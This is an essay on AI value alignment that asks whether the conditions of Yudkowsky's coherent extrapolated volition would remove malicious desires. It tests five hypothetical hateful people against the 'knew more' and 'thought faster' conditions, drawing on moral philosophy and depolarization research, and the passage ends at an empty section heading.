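# Would the conditions of coherent extrapolated volition screen out malice?

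## The proposal, and five hateful people to test it on

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for what a superintelligent machine should do with its power. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that such a machine should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought better, were closer to their own ideals and had spent longer growing up together. The machine should follow this rather than its programmers' idea of the good or people's stated requests. Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist, wrote the essay for the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

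People sometimes want others to suffer. A machine that carries out humanity's wishes could carry out those wishes too, unless extrapolation removes them. Yudkowsky hoped it would. He wrote that extrapolation "seeks out the light in human nature", but added, "I think. I'm not sure about this part."

### Decisions and volitions

The essay starts with a man called Fred, who faces two boxes, A and B, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in B. His decision is box A, but Yudkowsky would call box B his volition, because Fred would have asked for B if he had known where the diamond was. A helper who gives Fred box A because he asked for it has not helped him.

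Fred's mistake can be described in three ways. He is disappointed when he opens the box, he will later wish he had chosen differently, and he wanted box A only because he guessed that it held the diamond. All three are true of Fred, but with hatred the third can be true without the first two. A man who kills an innocent neighbour in revenge may feel no disappointment and die content, even though knowing a single fact would have stopped him.

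The economist John Harsanyi had already drawn this distinction in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*. In his example, a patient named Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes it is the best one, when medicine A is the one that would work. Ron's actual preference is for B. His informed preference, the one he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it, is for A, and Harsanyi holds that ethics should go by the informed one. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a page in the online encyclopedia Arbital, lists Harsanyi's theory among the idea's closest academic antecedents, next to the "reflective equilibrium" of John Rawls and Nelson Goodman, in which a person adjusts principles and particular judgments until they fit together. Yudkowsky goes further than Harsanyi and would correct a person's reasoning, character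 and upbringing as well as their information.

Nobody can read a person's volition directly, so someone has to specify a procedure for working it out. In extrapolation, as Yudkowsky imagines it, the machine starts from a model of the person's present mind, perhaps a complete readout of the brain, and predicts what that person would want after the improvements. The real Fred stays unchanged. Yudkowsky compares the process to climbing a mountain from the foothills of the current self, with no way to reach down from the summit and lift the person up. This starting point matters a great deal for hatred, because the machine may not simply predict what Fred would want if he were kind. Something in Fred as he is now has to lead to that kindness.

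Yudkowsky would not let people treat one another like this. If Fred has heard a friend's argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his decision, because humans guess badly at each other's deeper wishes and are too ready to meddle for the other person's own good. He thinks a superintelligence needs different precautions. In his view, a machine that warned Fred his wish was dangerous, then granted it because Fred insisted, would be doing something close to murder.

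### Why the programmers should not choose

Yudkowsky objects to the obvious alternative, writing good values into the machine, because the programmers may be wrong about those values and may leave no way to correct the mistake. In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, which he wrote years after the essay, he imagines that ancient Greeks in the programmers' place would have told the machine to aim for glorious deaths in battle. Respectable people once thought slavery was normal, and he sees no reason to think that people today are free of such errors.

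He also objects on grounds of fairness that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". He imagines that the first people able to build a superintelligence are al-Qaeda programmers who are unusually careful and afraid of getting it wrong. They ask themselves what advice they would give an atheist American Jew in the same position. They could usefully tell him to distrust his present self, extrapolate a wiser one, and include the whole world in the extrapolation, whereas he would ignore advice to implement the Qur'an. They should then follow that advice themselves, and Yudkowsky intends to follow the advice he would give them.

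You can use the story to test a rule by asking whether you would be content for someone whose values horrify you to build an AI with the same rule. The story doesn't show that the outcome would be good.

### The formula

Yudkowsky compressed the proposal into one sentence of what he called poetry. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is its wish on these conditions:

- if we "knew more": the person has the relevant facts, as Fred would if he could see into box B;
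- if we "thought faster": the person has had longer to think and more brainpower to do it with, and so finds the simple way to reach a banana instead of an elaborate system of ropes and sticks;
- if we "were more the people we wished we were": the person has lost the traits that he or she would like to lose, and gained the ones he or she would like to have;
- if we "had grown up farther together": the person has matured among other people, arguing with them and learning from them, and not alone in a padded cell;
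- where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges": if the machine cannot predict what people would decide, it leaves the choice open for them;
- where our wishes "cohere rather than interfere": the machine acts on strong agreement among many people's volitions, provided that strong disagreement does not counter it;
- "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated": the machine counts only those desires that the person would want it to count;
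- "interpreted as we wish that interpreted": the procedure may revise or replace itself if that is what people turn out to want.

Yudkowsky calls all of this an "initial dynamic", a procedure that the programmers start and that humanity's extrapolated wishes may then rewrite or throw out. He ultimately wants to ask humanity what code it would like the machine to run, and the answer might be a constitution, a different sort of machine, or no machine at all. He guessed that the successor would contain a bill of rights. But he refused to write one into the first version, "for I am not that wise", and expected that at least three of any ten rights he drew up would be mistakes.

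A wiser humanity could therefore add protections that the programmers would have gotten wrong. But any cruelty that survives the first extrapolation also influences the rules for what comes next.

Yudkowsky no longer offers CEV as something to try first. On Arbital he reserves it for people who are already extremely confident that they can align a machine with a very complicated goal. He thinks the first advanced AI should be a "Task AGI", a system for limited jobs, and that CEV might serve as an agreed aim for the second. In 2023 he was more pessimistic, writing that CEV "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans to try implementing", where baseline humans are people of ordinary, unenhanced intelligence. He was replying to an objection from Thomas Cederborg about people who genuinely want others to live in hell. On Arbital he also restates the conditions so that people would know everything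 the AI knows, consider all the arguments at its speed, and know themselves perfectly, with better self-control. The new list leaves out growing up together, which would matter for anyone who hates because of the company he keeps.

### Wanting harm for its own sake

Most of the harm people do to one another is a by-product of pursuing something else. A robber wants the money and would be just as willing to get it without hurting anybody. A malicious want is a desire, held for its own sake, for another person to suffer or lose. Schopenhauer drew much the same distinction in 1840 between egoism, in which people harm others while pursuing their own ends, and malice, in which the harm is the end.

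In the essay, Yudkowsky worries mostly about egoism. He imagines that 80 percent of humanity turn out, even after extrapolation, to be "bastards" who would let anyone with computing power do anything with it, including create innocent beings and torture them. They pass this rule because it does them no harm and they don't mind the torture. Selfishness of this kind might fade in a rich enough future, since a robber with all the money he can use has little reason to rob. Abundance does nothing to reduce malice, because a malicious person wants the victim to lose. And although the selfish majority would pass the rule, others would use it, including some people who wanted to torture.

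Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* defines a person as having antisocial preferences if he will accept a loss to leave other people poorer or unhappier. Economists look for this malice with games in which players can pay to destroy each other's money. A player who does so with nothing to gain is not after profit. The same piece distinguishes such spite from altruistic punishment, in which people pay to punish someone who broke a social norm.

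Malice held for its own sake can still have a reason behind it. A father who believes that a certain man killed his child may want the man to suffer, with no further aim, yet lose that desire entirely on learning that the man was innocent. Malice can rest on a belief, a mood, or the opinions of friends. Malice is endorsed when its holder approves of it on reflection, and endorsed malice is the kind most likely to cause problems for the proposal.

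### Five people

The mistaken hater's daughter died from drinking bad water, and he believes the people of the next village poisoned the well. He wants them to die as she did. In fact, a leaking latrine contaminated the well.

The ashamed hater wants her sister ruined. Her sister has always done better in life, and news of her sister's setbacks gives her a little pleasure. She thinks this is vile, and if a pill could take the feeling away, she would swallow it tonight.

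The follower wants to see the members of a local sect humiliated in the street. He has no quarrel of his own with them. He sincerely hates the sect, but only because everyone he knows does. If he had grown up in a different town, he might have hated a different group.

The punisher wants the wicked to suffer unbearable pain forever. She has murderers and torturers in mind, has the facts about them right, and thinks endless pain is no more than they deserve.

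The sadist wants to torment a helpless stranger. He has no grievance against the stranger and does not think the stranger deserves it. He enjoys cruelty, fully understands what it is like for the victim, and approves of himself as he is.

There is some evidence that real people share the punisher's views, though she may look like the least realistic of the five. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 3,082 adults in six countries that included the question of whether, if hell did not exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". After strict exclusions, somewhere between a tenth and a quarter of the remaining respondents, depending on the country, agreed and gave consistent answers to related questions. These results suggest that the idea is not alien to people, although the researchers acknowledge that online answers to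 an abstract hypothetical are poor evidence of what anyone would really do.

Whether the punisher is malicious depends on what she wants the pain for. One might object that she isn't, because she punishes norm-breakers and economists class that with the social virtues. If she wanted the pain to deter other murderers, it would be a means, and she would have to give it up once it deterred nobody. But she wants it to continue even then. Retributivists hold that a wrongdoer's suffering is good in itself, and endless pain for people who can never harm anyone again serves no other purpose.

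She and the sadist are the two clear holders of endorsed malice, but they approve of it for different reasons. She appeals to a moral principle and he appeals only to his own enjoyment, so an argument that persuaded her might not persuade him. In real people the types overlap. Wanting to create hell correlated at 0.25 with a measure of sadism in the same survey, which is weak but suggests that some talk of justice conceals a taste for pain. The pure cases are useful because the malice in each has a different basis, so an improvement that cures the mistaken hater may do nothing for the follower.

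### Four ways for a hateful want to fail

In the best outcome, the person no longer wants the thing, so the machine has nothing to weigh. The extrapolated father, who knows about the latrine, no longer wishes the villagers dead, just as the Fred who has seen the diamond no longer asks for box A.

If the want survives, the machine may give it less weight. Yudkowsky has three measures for this: muddle (how far a volition contradicts itself), spread (how unpredictable it is) and distance (how hard it would be to explain to the present person). Other people's volitions may also outweigh the want. Coherence depends on how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, clear preference among 10 percent of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one among 60 percent. People who would hate to live beside a torture chamber could block one in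 this way.

Lastly, the designer may add a filter, a rule that excludes certain wants because of their content. Although Harsanyi trusted informed preferences, he thought that a society adding up its members' interests should leave out their "external preferences", roughly those about other people's lives rather than their own.

These ways of screening out a want differ in how far they depart from neutrality. A procedure is neutral if it treats people's wants alike whatever their moral content, so that the designer's own values do not decide which wants count. Harsanyi gives two arguments for something like neutrality. He holds that making a competent adult live by our values instead of his own is a morally unacceptable imposition. He also holds that we have no rational grounds for defining that adult's real interests by our standards unless we can argue that ours are superior, and he finds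 it hard even to imagine such an argument. Both arguments concern how a person runs his own life, whereas a hateful want is about how somebody else's life should go. It is much less obvious that respect for the sadist requires anyone to take his plans for the stranger into account. That may be why Harsanyi could defend people's own preferences so firmly and still exclude some of them.

Dropping the want seems to require the fewest moral assumptions. The father gives up his revenge because he learns a fact, without anyone ruling against revenge, and the same treatment would remove a generous want that rested on a mistake. The al-Qaeda programmers could adopt the procedure without first agreeing with anyone about cruelty. It still makes some moral assumptions, because somebody chose the conditions, and extrapolating people towards who they wish to be favours the part of them that does the wishing.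 Yudkowsky concedes that handing the decision to humanity "is still a decision", and on Arbital he admits that terms like "know more" seem value-laden.

Discounting stays neutral as long as the measures don't depend on what a want is about, though a designer who knew which wants tend to be muddled could set the scales to get the result he wants. Outweighing is neutral in the way an election is. It protects the stranger only if enough people care about him, and the result can depend on the rule for counting.

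A filter is the hardest option to justify because the designer has to specify what to exclude. A rule against cruelty has the same form as a rule against blasphemy, which the al-Qaeda programmers would want to add. Yudkowsky considered a version of CEV that extrapolates compassion and leaves out hatred, and asked where the decision to prefer compassion had come from. He answered that it came from a human mind, so the machine can find it there, under the wish to be a better person. If most people had no such wish, a designer who filtered out their hatred would be overruling humanity while claiming to consult it. Yudkowsky wrote of tampering with CEV to make it come out right that "one may as well abandon that solution entirely".

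He did keep one safeguard. Programmers may not steer a running CEV, but before the final launch they may refuse to continue, or appoint a "Last Judge" who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. A no stops the whole project, so it blocks humanity's kind wishes as well as the sadist's.

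## If we knew more: hatred that rests on false beliefs

Knowing more is the mildest of the conditions. Fred keeps his character, his upbringing and his taste for diamonds, and learns only that the diamond is in box B. More knowledge can remove hatred in the same way only if the hatred depends on a false belief, as Fred's request for box A depended on a wrong guess.

A farmer wants his neighbor's dog dead because he thinks it kills his sheep, and he stops wanting this once he learns that a wolf is killing them. The father's want also depends on a belief, even though he wants nothing beyond the villagers' deaths. He could learn about the latrine and still hate them without contradicting himself, but few people can keep seeking revenge on someone they know did nothing.

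Here, a hateful desire is belief-dependent if correcting a false belief would end it, and terminal if it would remain whatever facts its holder learned. David Hume wrote in the 1730s that the understanding can condemn a passion only when it rests on a false supposition or when we act on it by means too weak for its end. The philosopher Hubin adds that if a desire is irrational only because of what its holder believes, the fault isn't intrinsic to the desire. The father can therefore give up his revenge on the villagers without changing his view of revenge itself.

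Nobody has to persuade the father for his volition to take the latrine into account, even if he would throw out any visitor who mentioned latrines. In Yudkowsky's ideal case, which the machine tries to approximate, someone reaches into the mind and inserts the new knowledge. The father can't protect the want by being stubborn either. If Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, refuses to discuss what should happen if it is, and would still be indignant to find box A empty, Yudkowsky calls his volition muddled.

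### Five people learn the facts

Correcting the man's false belief clearly removes his hatred of the villagers, but it might not if he had hated them for ten years. People go on avoiding a food they ate just before a stomach bug, even when they know the food was harmless, and hatred may persist in the same way. The facts may also give him someone new to hate, such as whoever dug the latrine too close to the well.

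People who knew more would learn damning facts as well as exonerating ones. A woman who thinks fondly of her old neighbor may learn that he informed on her brother to the secret police. She would also learn what the police threatened him with, which might or might not soften her. More knowledge would end some hatreds and start others, and it is hard to guess whether it would end more than it started.

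The ashamed hater has little to learn, because her sister really has done better, and envy based on an accurate comparison contains no error to correct. If she envied her sister for a marriage that seemed happy but was miserable, learning the truth might lessen her envy.

Whether the follower would still hate the sect if he knew more depends largely on what his neighbors actually think. Knowing more would correct any false rumors he believes about the sect. It might also show him that he is wrong about the town. Perhaps half the people he knows only pretend to detest the sect because each assumes that everyone else does. If he found that out, he would lose the consensus he was following. But if the town's hatred is real, the only other thing he would learn is that he copied his own from his neighbors, and he may not mind that.

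The sadist has no false belief that matters here. He already knows that the stranger is innocent and that it hurts.

### The punisher without God

Knowing more might or might not change what the punisher wants. She may want the wicked in hell because she believes God wants them there, in which case she would stop wanting it if she lost that belief. Or the belief may have led her long ago to an idea of a just world in which the wicked burn, and she could keep that idea without the belief.

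Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, argued that even a ruthless dictator's extrapolated wishes would probably produce a good future. When a commenter brought up religious zealots who want people to burn in hell, Habryka replied that true beliefs are too useful for many people to prefer false ones about anything important, and that a zealot would need an unusually strong commitment to keep believing while knowing everything about the world. The commenter answered that this assumes the zealot wants hell because God does. If the zealot has come to see hell as part of justice, the preference "would survive God's own dissolution". Another commenter pointed out that a person whose wishes a superintelligence carries out is in something like God's position, so someone who thought a god could rightly send people to hell might conclude that doing so was now her role.

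In Yudkowsky's own essay, a kind desire outlasts the false belief it rested on. Fred hopes to grow one day into a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. The machine predicts that this hope will deepen over the years, even after Fred realizes that celestial beings are a myth of his home islands. Yudkowsky needs desires to be able to outlast beliefs, because otherwise people would lose their ideals along with the stories that taught them. But that means a cruel desire can also survive the loss of the false belief behind it.

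The six-country survey in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* happens to bear on this point. Respondents were asked to suppose that hell did not exist, so the wish to create it evidently didn't rest on a belief that hell is real. It could still have rested on a belief about what God wants, because respondents weren't asked to suppose that God didn't exist. The second possibility seems to describe this punisher better, who talks about what murderers deserve and has the facts about them right.

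The machine could simply inform her that nobody deserves endless pain if that were a fact of the kind one can look up. Yudkowsky allows that there may be moral reasoning so compelling that anyone who listened with an open mind would have to accept it. He says extrapolation would find such reasoning if it existed, but he doesn't expect that it does. Whether a less conclusive argument could persuade her is a question about thinking, which the next condition covers.

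### Brandt's test

In the cases so far, people lost a want because they drew a conclusion. The American philosopher Richard Brandt thought that facts could also weaken wants that people had never reasoned their way into. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he proposed a test called cognitive psychotherapy, which has little to do with the treatments that go by similar names. As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, a person tests a desire by repeatedly calling the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at a suitable moment. The desire counts as rational if it would survive this process, and irrational otherwise.

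The repetition makes sense given Brandt's view that people come to want a type of event when it has gone together with pleasant events in the past, much as a dog comes to like the sound of its dish. For example, a boy might see a man from the next valley beat his brother, and want people from that valley hurt from then on. He didn't reach his hatred by inference, so telling him once that most of them are harmless may do very little. If he pictures ordinary people from the valley in detail each time the hatred rises, the link between them and the beating might weaken.

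In his contribution to *Preferences* (Fehige and Wessels, 1998), Brandt listed seven faults that such reflection can expose. Several describe familiar ways of coming to hate. The boy has generalized from an abnormal case. The follower has adopted what his teachers suggested to him. The mistaken hater has a false belief, and a man who wants his rival dead only while he is drunk and furious is influenced by a temporary state. Brandt's test therefore does more than correct factual errors. It might weaken a hatred that persists by habit after its reason is gone, including the one the father may still feel after ten years.

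Brandt allows the therapist to use only information. The therapist may not appeal to anyone's prestige, use rewards or punishments, induce relaxation artificially or use evaluative language, so nobody may tell the boy that his hatred is ugly. Brandt wanted to keep other people's values out of the process, for much the same reason that Yudkowsky refuses to build a preference for compassion into the machine.

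Brandt conceded that some desires resist extinction because people learned them so firmly and so early, and that his definition counts these desires as rational. Sennett considers this concession fatal to the definition. An alcoholic who has lost his family and his job, knows exactly why, and still wants to drink would have a rational desire. A hatred that a child picks up at home before he can read would also count as rational, even if it is baseless, because it is so deeply ingrained.

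In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Adrian Piper traces the problem to the word "relevant". Brandt defines information as relevant to a desire if it would affect that desire. So if no information would affect a desire, none is relevant, and the desire is rational whatever its object. A sadist can't be accused of ignoring his victim's pain if that pain doesn't affect his desire, because it is then irrelevant by definition.

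The opposite danger is that the test would destroy too much. Nearly all learned likings, including a fondness for Christmas carols and affection for one's mother, depend on associations that a determined therapist could undo. Brandt's answer, which Piper quotes in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, was that a desire is irrational only as far as repeated reflection "would actually diminish it". Piper objects that this still relies on what could conceivably happen, since nobody has run the therapy and "would" is a guess about an imaginary case. A superintelligence with a good model of the person would be better placed to guess than Brandt was. But better guesses wouldn't remove the danger, because reflection may weaken some people's kindness more easily than other people's hatred.

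Sennett also asks why vividness and repetition are allowed when relaxation isn't, since people can ordinarily believe a fact without hearing it forty times. Drugs and conditioning can change desires too, so a desire that gives way under the treatment wasn't necessarily a mistake. Unlike the father, who corrected an error when he learned about the latrine, a punisher who gives up on hell after ten thousand vivid sessions may only be worn out.

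### Knowing what the pain is like

A person could recite every fact about burning and have no idea what burning feels like. Brandt tries to close this gap by demanding vividness. Other philosophers hold that what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she were fully informed, and they face the same problem. Norlin (1995), reviewing Connie Rosati's attack on these full-information theories, notes that the theories require a person to comprehend her situation and her possible lives "both intellectually and imaginatively". In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) recommended the wider family of ideal-preference theories as a promising basis for a machine's goals.

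It is not obvious that anyone could know what many different lives are like. David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) considers several ways of getting this knowledge. A report leaves out what an experience is like. Living each life in turn fails for the later ones, because a person who remembers a dozen other lives cannot experience what it is like to know only one. She could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but Sobel saw little reason to trust the judgment of someone who had been through that. Rosati argued similarly that appreciating a life takes a certain personality, and that no one person can have all the personalities required.

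These theories concern a person's own possible lives, but the same difficulty arises with a victim's life. Part of the terror of torture is not knowing whether it will end. A sadist who takes the victim's place, knowing he will be released after an hour, learns something about pain but does not feel that terror. The machine could make him forget that he will get out. Yudkowsky's formula specifies only that people "knew more", which leaves open whether they must know the victim's experience this fully.

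If knowing more includes a full sense of what victims go through, it seems most likely to change people who are indifferent. Some of the selfish majority in Yudkowsky's bad scenario may not mind the torture because they have never pictured it. If they have ordinary sympathies, a full sense of the victims' suffering could stir those sympathies, and the rule that permits the torture might lose its majority.

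The sadist wants the stranger to suffer, so a fuller sense of the stranger's agony gives him more of what he enjoys. Brandt's theory allows for this, because he says that vividly representing the facts may strengthen a preference as well as reverse it. Cruelty can even require a good grasp of other minds, as when a clever bully chooses words that will hurt.

He could feel the pain as the victim does, remember it perfectly once back in his own character, and still want the stranger to go through it. One might object that he hasn't really grasped the pain if it still pleases him, since pain as the victim feels it includes a desperate wish for it to stop. He would have that wish in the victim's place, but it would be about his own pain. If the machine made him extend the wish to the stranger, it would be giving him sympathy as well as information.

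Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, reports a related objection from Rosati that full information leaves a person with her current motivational system, so it can't properly address what kind of person she should be. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are part of that system. This reply helps with the ashamed hater, who has an ideal of herself without envy, but not with the sadist, who already fits his ideal of himself.

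### Correcting people's beliefs about their opponents

Psychologists and political scientists have tried a small version of the first condition on American Democrats and Republicans. *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans' support for partisan violence* (Mernyk et al., 2022) reports four studies with 4,741 participants, run before and after the 2020 presidential election and the attack on the Capitol. Participants from both parties overestimated the other side's support for political violence by between 245 and 442 percent. The researchers then told some of them the real figures. In one experiment this cut participants' own support for violence by 34 percent, and in another it cut their willingness to take part by 44 percent. Support was still lower about a month later.

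That is a large and fairly durable effect for a few sentences of information. But the percentages are reductions from a low starting point, and the outcome is a survey answer. The result also fits the farmer better than the father. Someone who backs violence because he thinks the other side is preparing it wants to be safe, and he relaxes when he hears that they aren't. The result is good evidence that some support for harm rests on false beliefs, but it is little evidence about harm that people want for its own sake.

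In a much larger experiment, Voelkel and colleagues (2024) tested 25 short interventions on 32,059 Americans. They describe the results in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, the main report of the Strengthening Democracy Challenge. Correcting people's mistakes about their rivals' views was among the best ways to reduce support for undemocratic practices, such as ignoring a court ruling to help one's own party. But dislike of the other side fell most when the treatments introduced sympathetic, relatable people with different politics, or stressed an identity that both sides shared. The best of these treatments lowered animosity by about ten points on a hundred-point scale. This probably fits Brandt's view, since seeing a likable opponent is a vivid way to learn about the other side.

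Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood (2025), in *Why depolarization is hard*, pooled 77 treatments from 25 published studies and found an average reduction in animosity of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, which faded within two weeks. In two large experiments of their own, they found that giving people several treatments at once, or the same kind of treatment repeatedly, did not make the effect substantially larger or longer-lasting.

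The experiments underestimate what knowing more could do, because a few minutes of online material falls far short of ideally vivid reflection, and the participants then went back to the same news and friends. An extrapolated person wouldn't forget the correction by the end of the month. But the experiments probably overestimate the effect on extreme hatred. Most participants were ordinary partisans who mildly disliked the other party, and a treatment that reduces mild dislike may do nothing for a man who wants everyone in a village dead.

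### Who picks the facts

As long as the facts are plain, this condition is nearly neutral between people's values. People with opposite values can accept it in advance, partly because each side expects the truth to support it. Yudkowsky's hypothetical al-Qaeda programmers hope that enough extrapolation will bring the whole world to Islam. He jokes that he would rather they didn't check the result early, in case they "discover that we'll all end up as atheists". The two sides can also accept the condition without trusting each other, because neither chooses what people learn.

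Vivid information makes the problem worse. To give the punisher a full understanding of the crime and its punishment, the machine could have her dwell on a murdered child's last hour, or on the murderer in the ten-thousandth year of his burning. Both pictures would be accurate. The first would probably harden her and the second might break her resolve, and the order in which she sees them could matter too. Brandt's definition of relevance doesn't help the machine choose, because it counts any fact that would move her as relevant, and these facts move her in opposite directions.

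Making everything equally vivid would not solve this, because the murder took an hour and the punishment never ends, and any way of dividing her attention between them favors somebody's moral view. If the machine gives each an equal share, it shrinks the punishment almost to nothing. If it divides her attention in proportion to the suffering involved, the murder gets almost none, and she could fairly object that the machine is adding up pain when her whole case is that it matters who deserves it.

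The philosopher Norman Daniels, whom Sennett cites, suggested giving Brandt's therapy stronger techniques for desires that are clearly mistaken. Using them on the father's desire would be easy to defend, because anyone can check the well. But someone would have to decide that the punisher is mistaken before using them on her desire, and no fact about the murderers settles whether she is.

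## If we thought faster: whether reasoning dissolves hatred

An argument might change the punisher's mind where facts could not. Thinking faster would give her time to consider questions she may never have asked, such as what pain achieves in the ten-thousandth year of a punishment, or whether someone who killed at nineteen is in every sense the same person by then.

### More power and more arguments

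The man who wants the banana needs only an extra week of thought to find his simpler method. Yudkowsky uses "extra brainpower" to mean more computing power or more neurons for a person's existing mental processes. In the ideal case, the person would sit down and think for a year. The machine strengthens only the ways of thinking a person already has, so someone good at working out what frightens people would get better at that too.

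Better thinking helps most when people harm each other as a means to something else. For example, two villages may be fighting over a spring because nobody has noticed that a pipe could supply both. Yudkowsky lists poor solutions to cognitive problems among the causes of disagreement, and he expects faster thinking to bring people's wishes closer together. But a sadist wants a stranger's pain for its own sake, so more thought might just show him an easier way to cause it.

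On Arbital, Yudkowsky describes the improvement differently, as having time to consider more arguments. His example is someone who wants revenge on the Capulets, Juliet's family in Shakespeare's play, but might give it up after a long talk about how revenge affects civilizations in the long run. The talk does more than improve his planning, because it changes what he wants. But it relies on something he already cares about. A Montague who would rather live in a peaceful Verona than kill a Capulet can learn that he can't have both, but the talk gives him no reason to stop if he doesn't care what happens to Verona.

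### Singer's escalator

The philosopher Peter Singer made the best-known case that reasoning pushes people towards caring about everyone. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), he starts with people who have to justify themselves to their own group. If I want a bigger share of the food, I can't expect the others to accept "because it's me", since any of them could say the same. I have to give a reason that would also hold for them, such as having done more of the hunting. Once I argue like this, I have conceded that my interests don't count for more just because they are mine. It is then hard to explain why my tribe's interests should count for more just because it is my tribe. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator because it carries people further than they meant to go when they began arguing over food.

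In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), written with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, Singer later added an argument about where moral feelings come from. Evolution easily explains why people favor themselves and their relatives, whether or not they are right to do so, and this gives us some reason to distrust the feeling. Impartial concern for strangers is much harder to explain this way. One could extend the argument to the punisher, because evolution also easily explains why people like to see wrongdoers suffer. A group whose members enjoy punishing cheats will have fewer cheats. If she came to see her sense of justice as a device for discouraging theft, she might trust it less. She could answer that her love for her children has the same sort of origin and that she would still keep it.

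Other philosophers reached similar conclusions by different routes. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick agreed with his opponents that moral knowledge ultimately rests on intuition. But, as the London Review of Books' *On What Matters* recounts, he insisted that intuitions support utilitarianism once they are coherent. Utilitarians want to promote happiness, so they can approve of punishment only for its good effects, and endless punishment has hardly any. Derek Parfit thought that we can see some truths about reasons much as we see that one and one make two. According to Farnam Street's *Does Anything Matter*, one is that we can have reasons, though not always conclusive ones, to prevent other people's agony. If Parfit was right, a person who thought for long enough should come to see this, but Immanuel Kant and Jeremy Bentham both thought for a very long time and still disagreed deeply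 about right and wrong.

Singer's argument works well against people who favor their own side, but the punisher doesn't favor hers. She would send her own brother to hell if he were a torturer, and she would probably say she'd deserve the same if she were one. The philosopher R. M. Hare faced a similar case in *Freedom and Reason* (1963), because he thought moral judgments must apply to everyone alike. He admitted that a Nazi could meet this requirement by sincerely agreeing that he too should die if he turned out to be Jewish. Hare called such people fanatics and thought they were rare.

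The argument also works only if people want to justify themselves to others. The sadist wants to torment the stranger but doesn't claim that he is entitled to, so he never starts the reasoning that the argument describes.

### The coherent Caligula

Hume denied that reasoning alone could change what people ultimately want. In his example, a man who would rather let the whole world perish than have his finger scratched is not going against reason. The philosopher Steve Petersen presents the reasoning behind this as a dilemma in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016). Suppose someone gives up a final goal, a goal she pursues for its own sake. If she had a reason, she was judging the goal by some further standard, and that standard was her real final goal. If she had no reason, the change was arbitrary and she learned nothing. So an argument could turn the sadist away from cruelty only by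 appealing to something else he wants.

Petersen thinks this problem can be solved because people can judge their goals by how well they fit with one another and with everything else they believe, and this standard of coherence is too formal to be a goal itself. When Scrooge comes to value good cheer over money, we can say that he changed his values or that he found a better way to be happy. Petersen doubts that there is a sharp line between the two.

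Many cruel people may be like Scrooge. A man might torment strangers because he wants to feel powerful, and a year of thought could show him that he would feel more powerful sailing a ship through a storm. His cruelty would then turn out to be a clumsy way to get what he wanted. But some people may look for a deeper aim behind their cruelty and not find one.

Kant, and more recently Christine Korsgaard, hoped that coherence alone would make people moral. Korsgaard argues, roughly, that anyone who acts for reasons must value her own capacity to choose, because her choosing makes her aims worth pursuing. Consistency then requires her to value the same capacity in everyone else. In *Morality as consistency in living*, Allan Gibbard (1999) replied by imagining a coherent Caligula, a version of the Roman emperor who wants to maximize suffering. This Caligula has no false beliefs and never wants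 two incompatible things. He can value his own power to choose highly without seeing why he should value a senator's.

Sharon Street accepts that such a person is possible and thinks he wouldn't be making a mistake. In her view, people's reasons depend on the values they start with, so an ideally coherent Caligula would have conclusive reasons to torture others for fun. In a 2009 paper she defended a less harmful character, whom Parfit had invented to show that some preferences are irrational in themselves. This man cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday, although he has no false beliefs about either day.

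Street calls her version of this person Hortense and works out how she would live. Hortense schedules surgery for Tuesdays and skips the anesthetic to save money. But she knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and try to cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. She also has to hide the plan from her Tuesday self, which is difficult because on Tuesday she will remember it. She might decide that paying for the anesthetic is less trouble, and then she would behave like everyone else.

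Petersen thinks Hortense is incoherent, almost like two people fighting over one body. If so, the supposedly coherent Caligula might also turn out to be incoherent once his life was described in enough detail. But Hortense's conflict arises because her preferences change at midnight, and *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) points out that such changes complicate the case. Caligula doesn't have this problem because his preferences stay the same from day to day.

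### Looking for the sadist's mistake

A sadist who hates his own pain need not be contradicting himself, because he needs to believe only that his pain is bad for him. He would be seeking something he considers bad if he also believed that pain is bad no matter who feels it.

The sadist also seems to draw an arbitrary line between himself and the stranger. Singer's hunters can't justify a bigger share of the food by saying "because it's me", but they need the agreement of the people they say it to, whereas the sadist isn't asking the stranger to agree.

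A sadist may be imprudent, because cruel people make enemies and usually get found out. This argument probably restrains most real sadists, but it would be much weaker if a superintelligence were carrying out the sadist's wishes and could protect him from the consequences.

On Arbital, Yudkowsky rejects the idea that a valid moral argument should be able to persuade anyone who isn't making a clear mistake. A machine that wants only to make paperclips, for example, may understand every argument against killing people and still kill them for their atoms, without having made an error. He also says that the result of extrapolating a person determines what "right" means for that person. If a sadist is still cruel after considering all the arguments, cruelty may be right in the sadist's sense of the word. Yudkowsky could still call it wrong in his own sense, but he would have no argument that the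 sadist was bound to accept.

His hope for the proposal must therefore rest on what people have in common. The coherent Caligula shows only that a mind could reason perfectly and remain cruel. A real sadist probably has some sympathy for somebody, or gets indignant when someone cheats him, and an argument could start from either feeling. The sadist in the test has neither, so more thinking does not change him.

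### Arguments in favor of hatred

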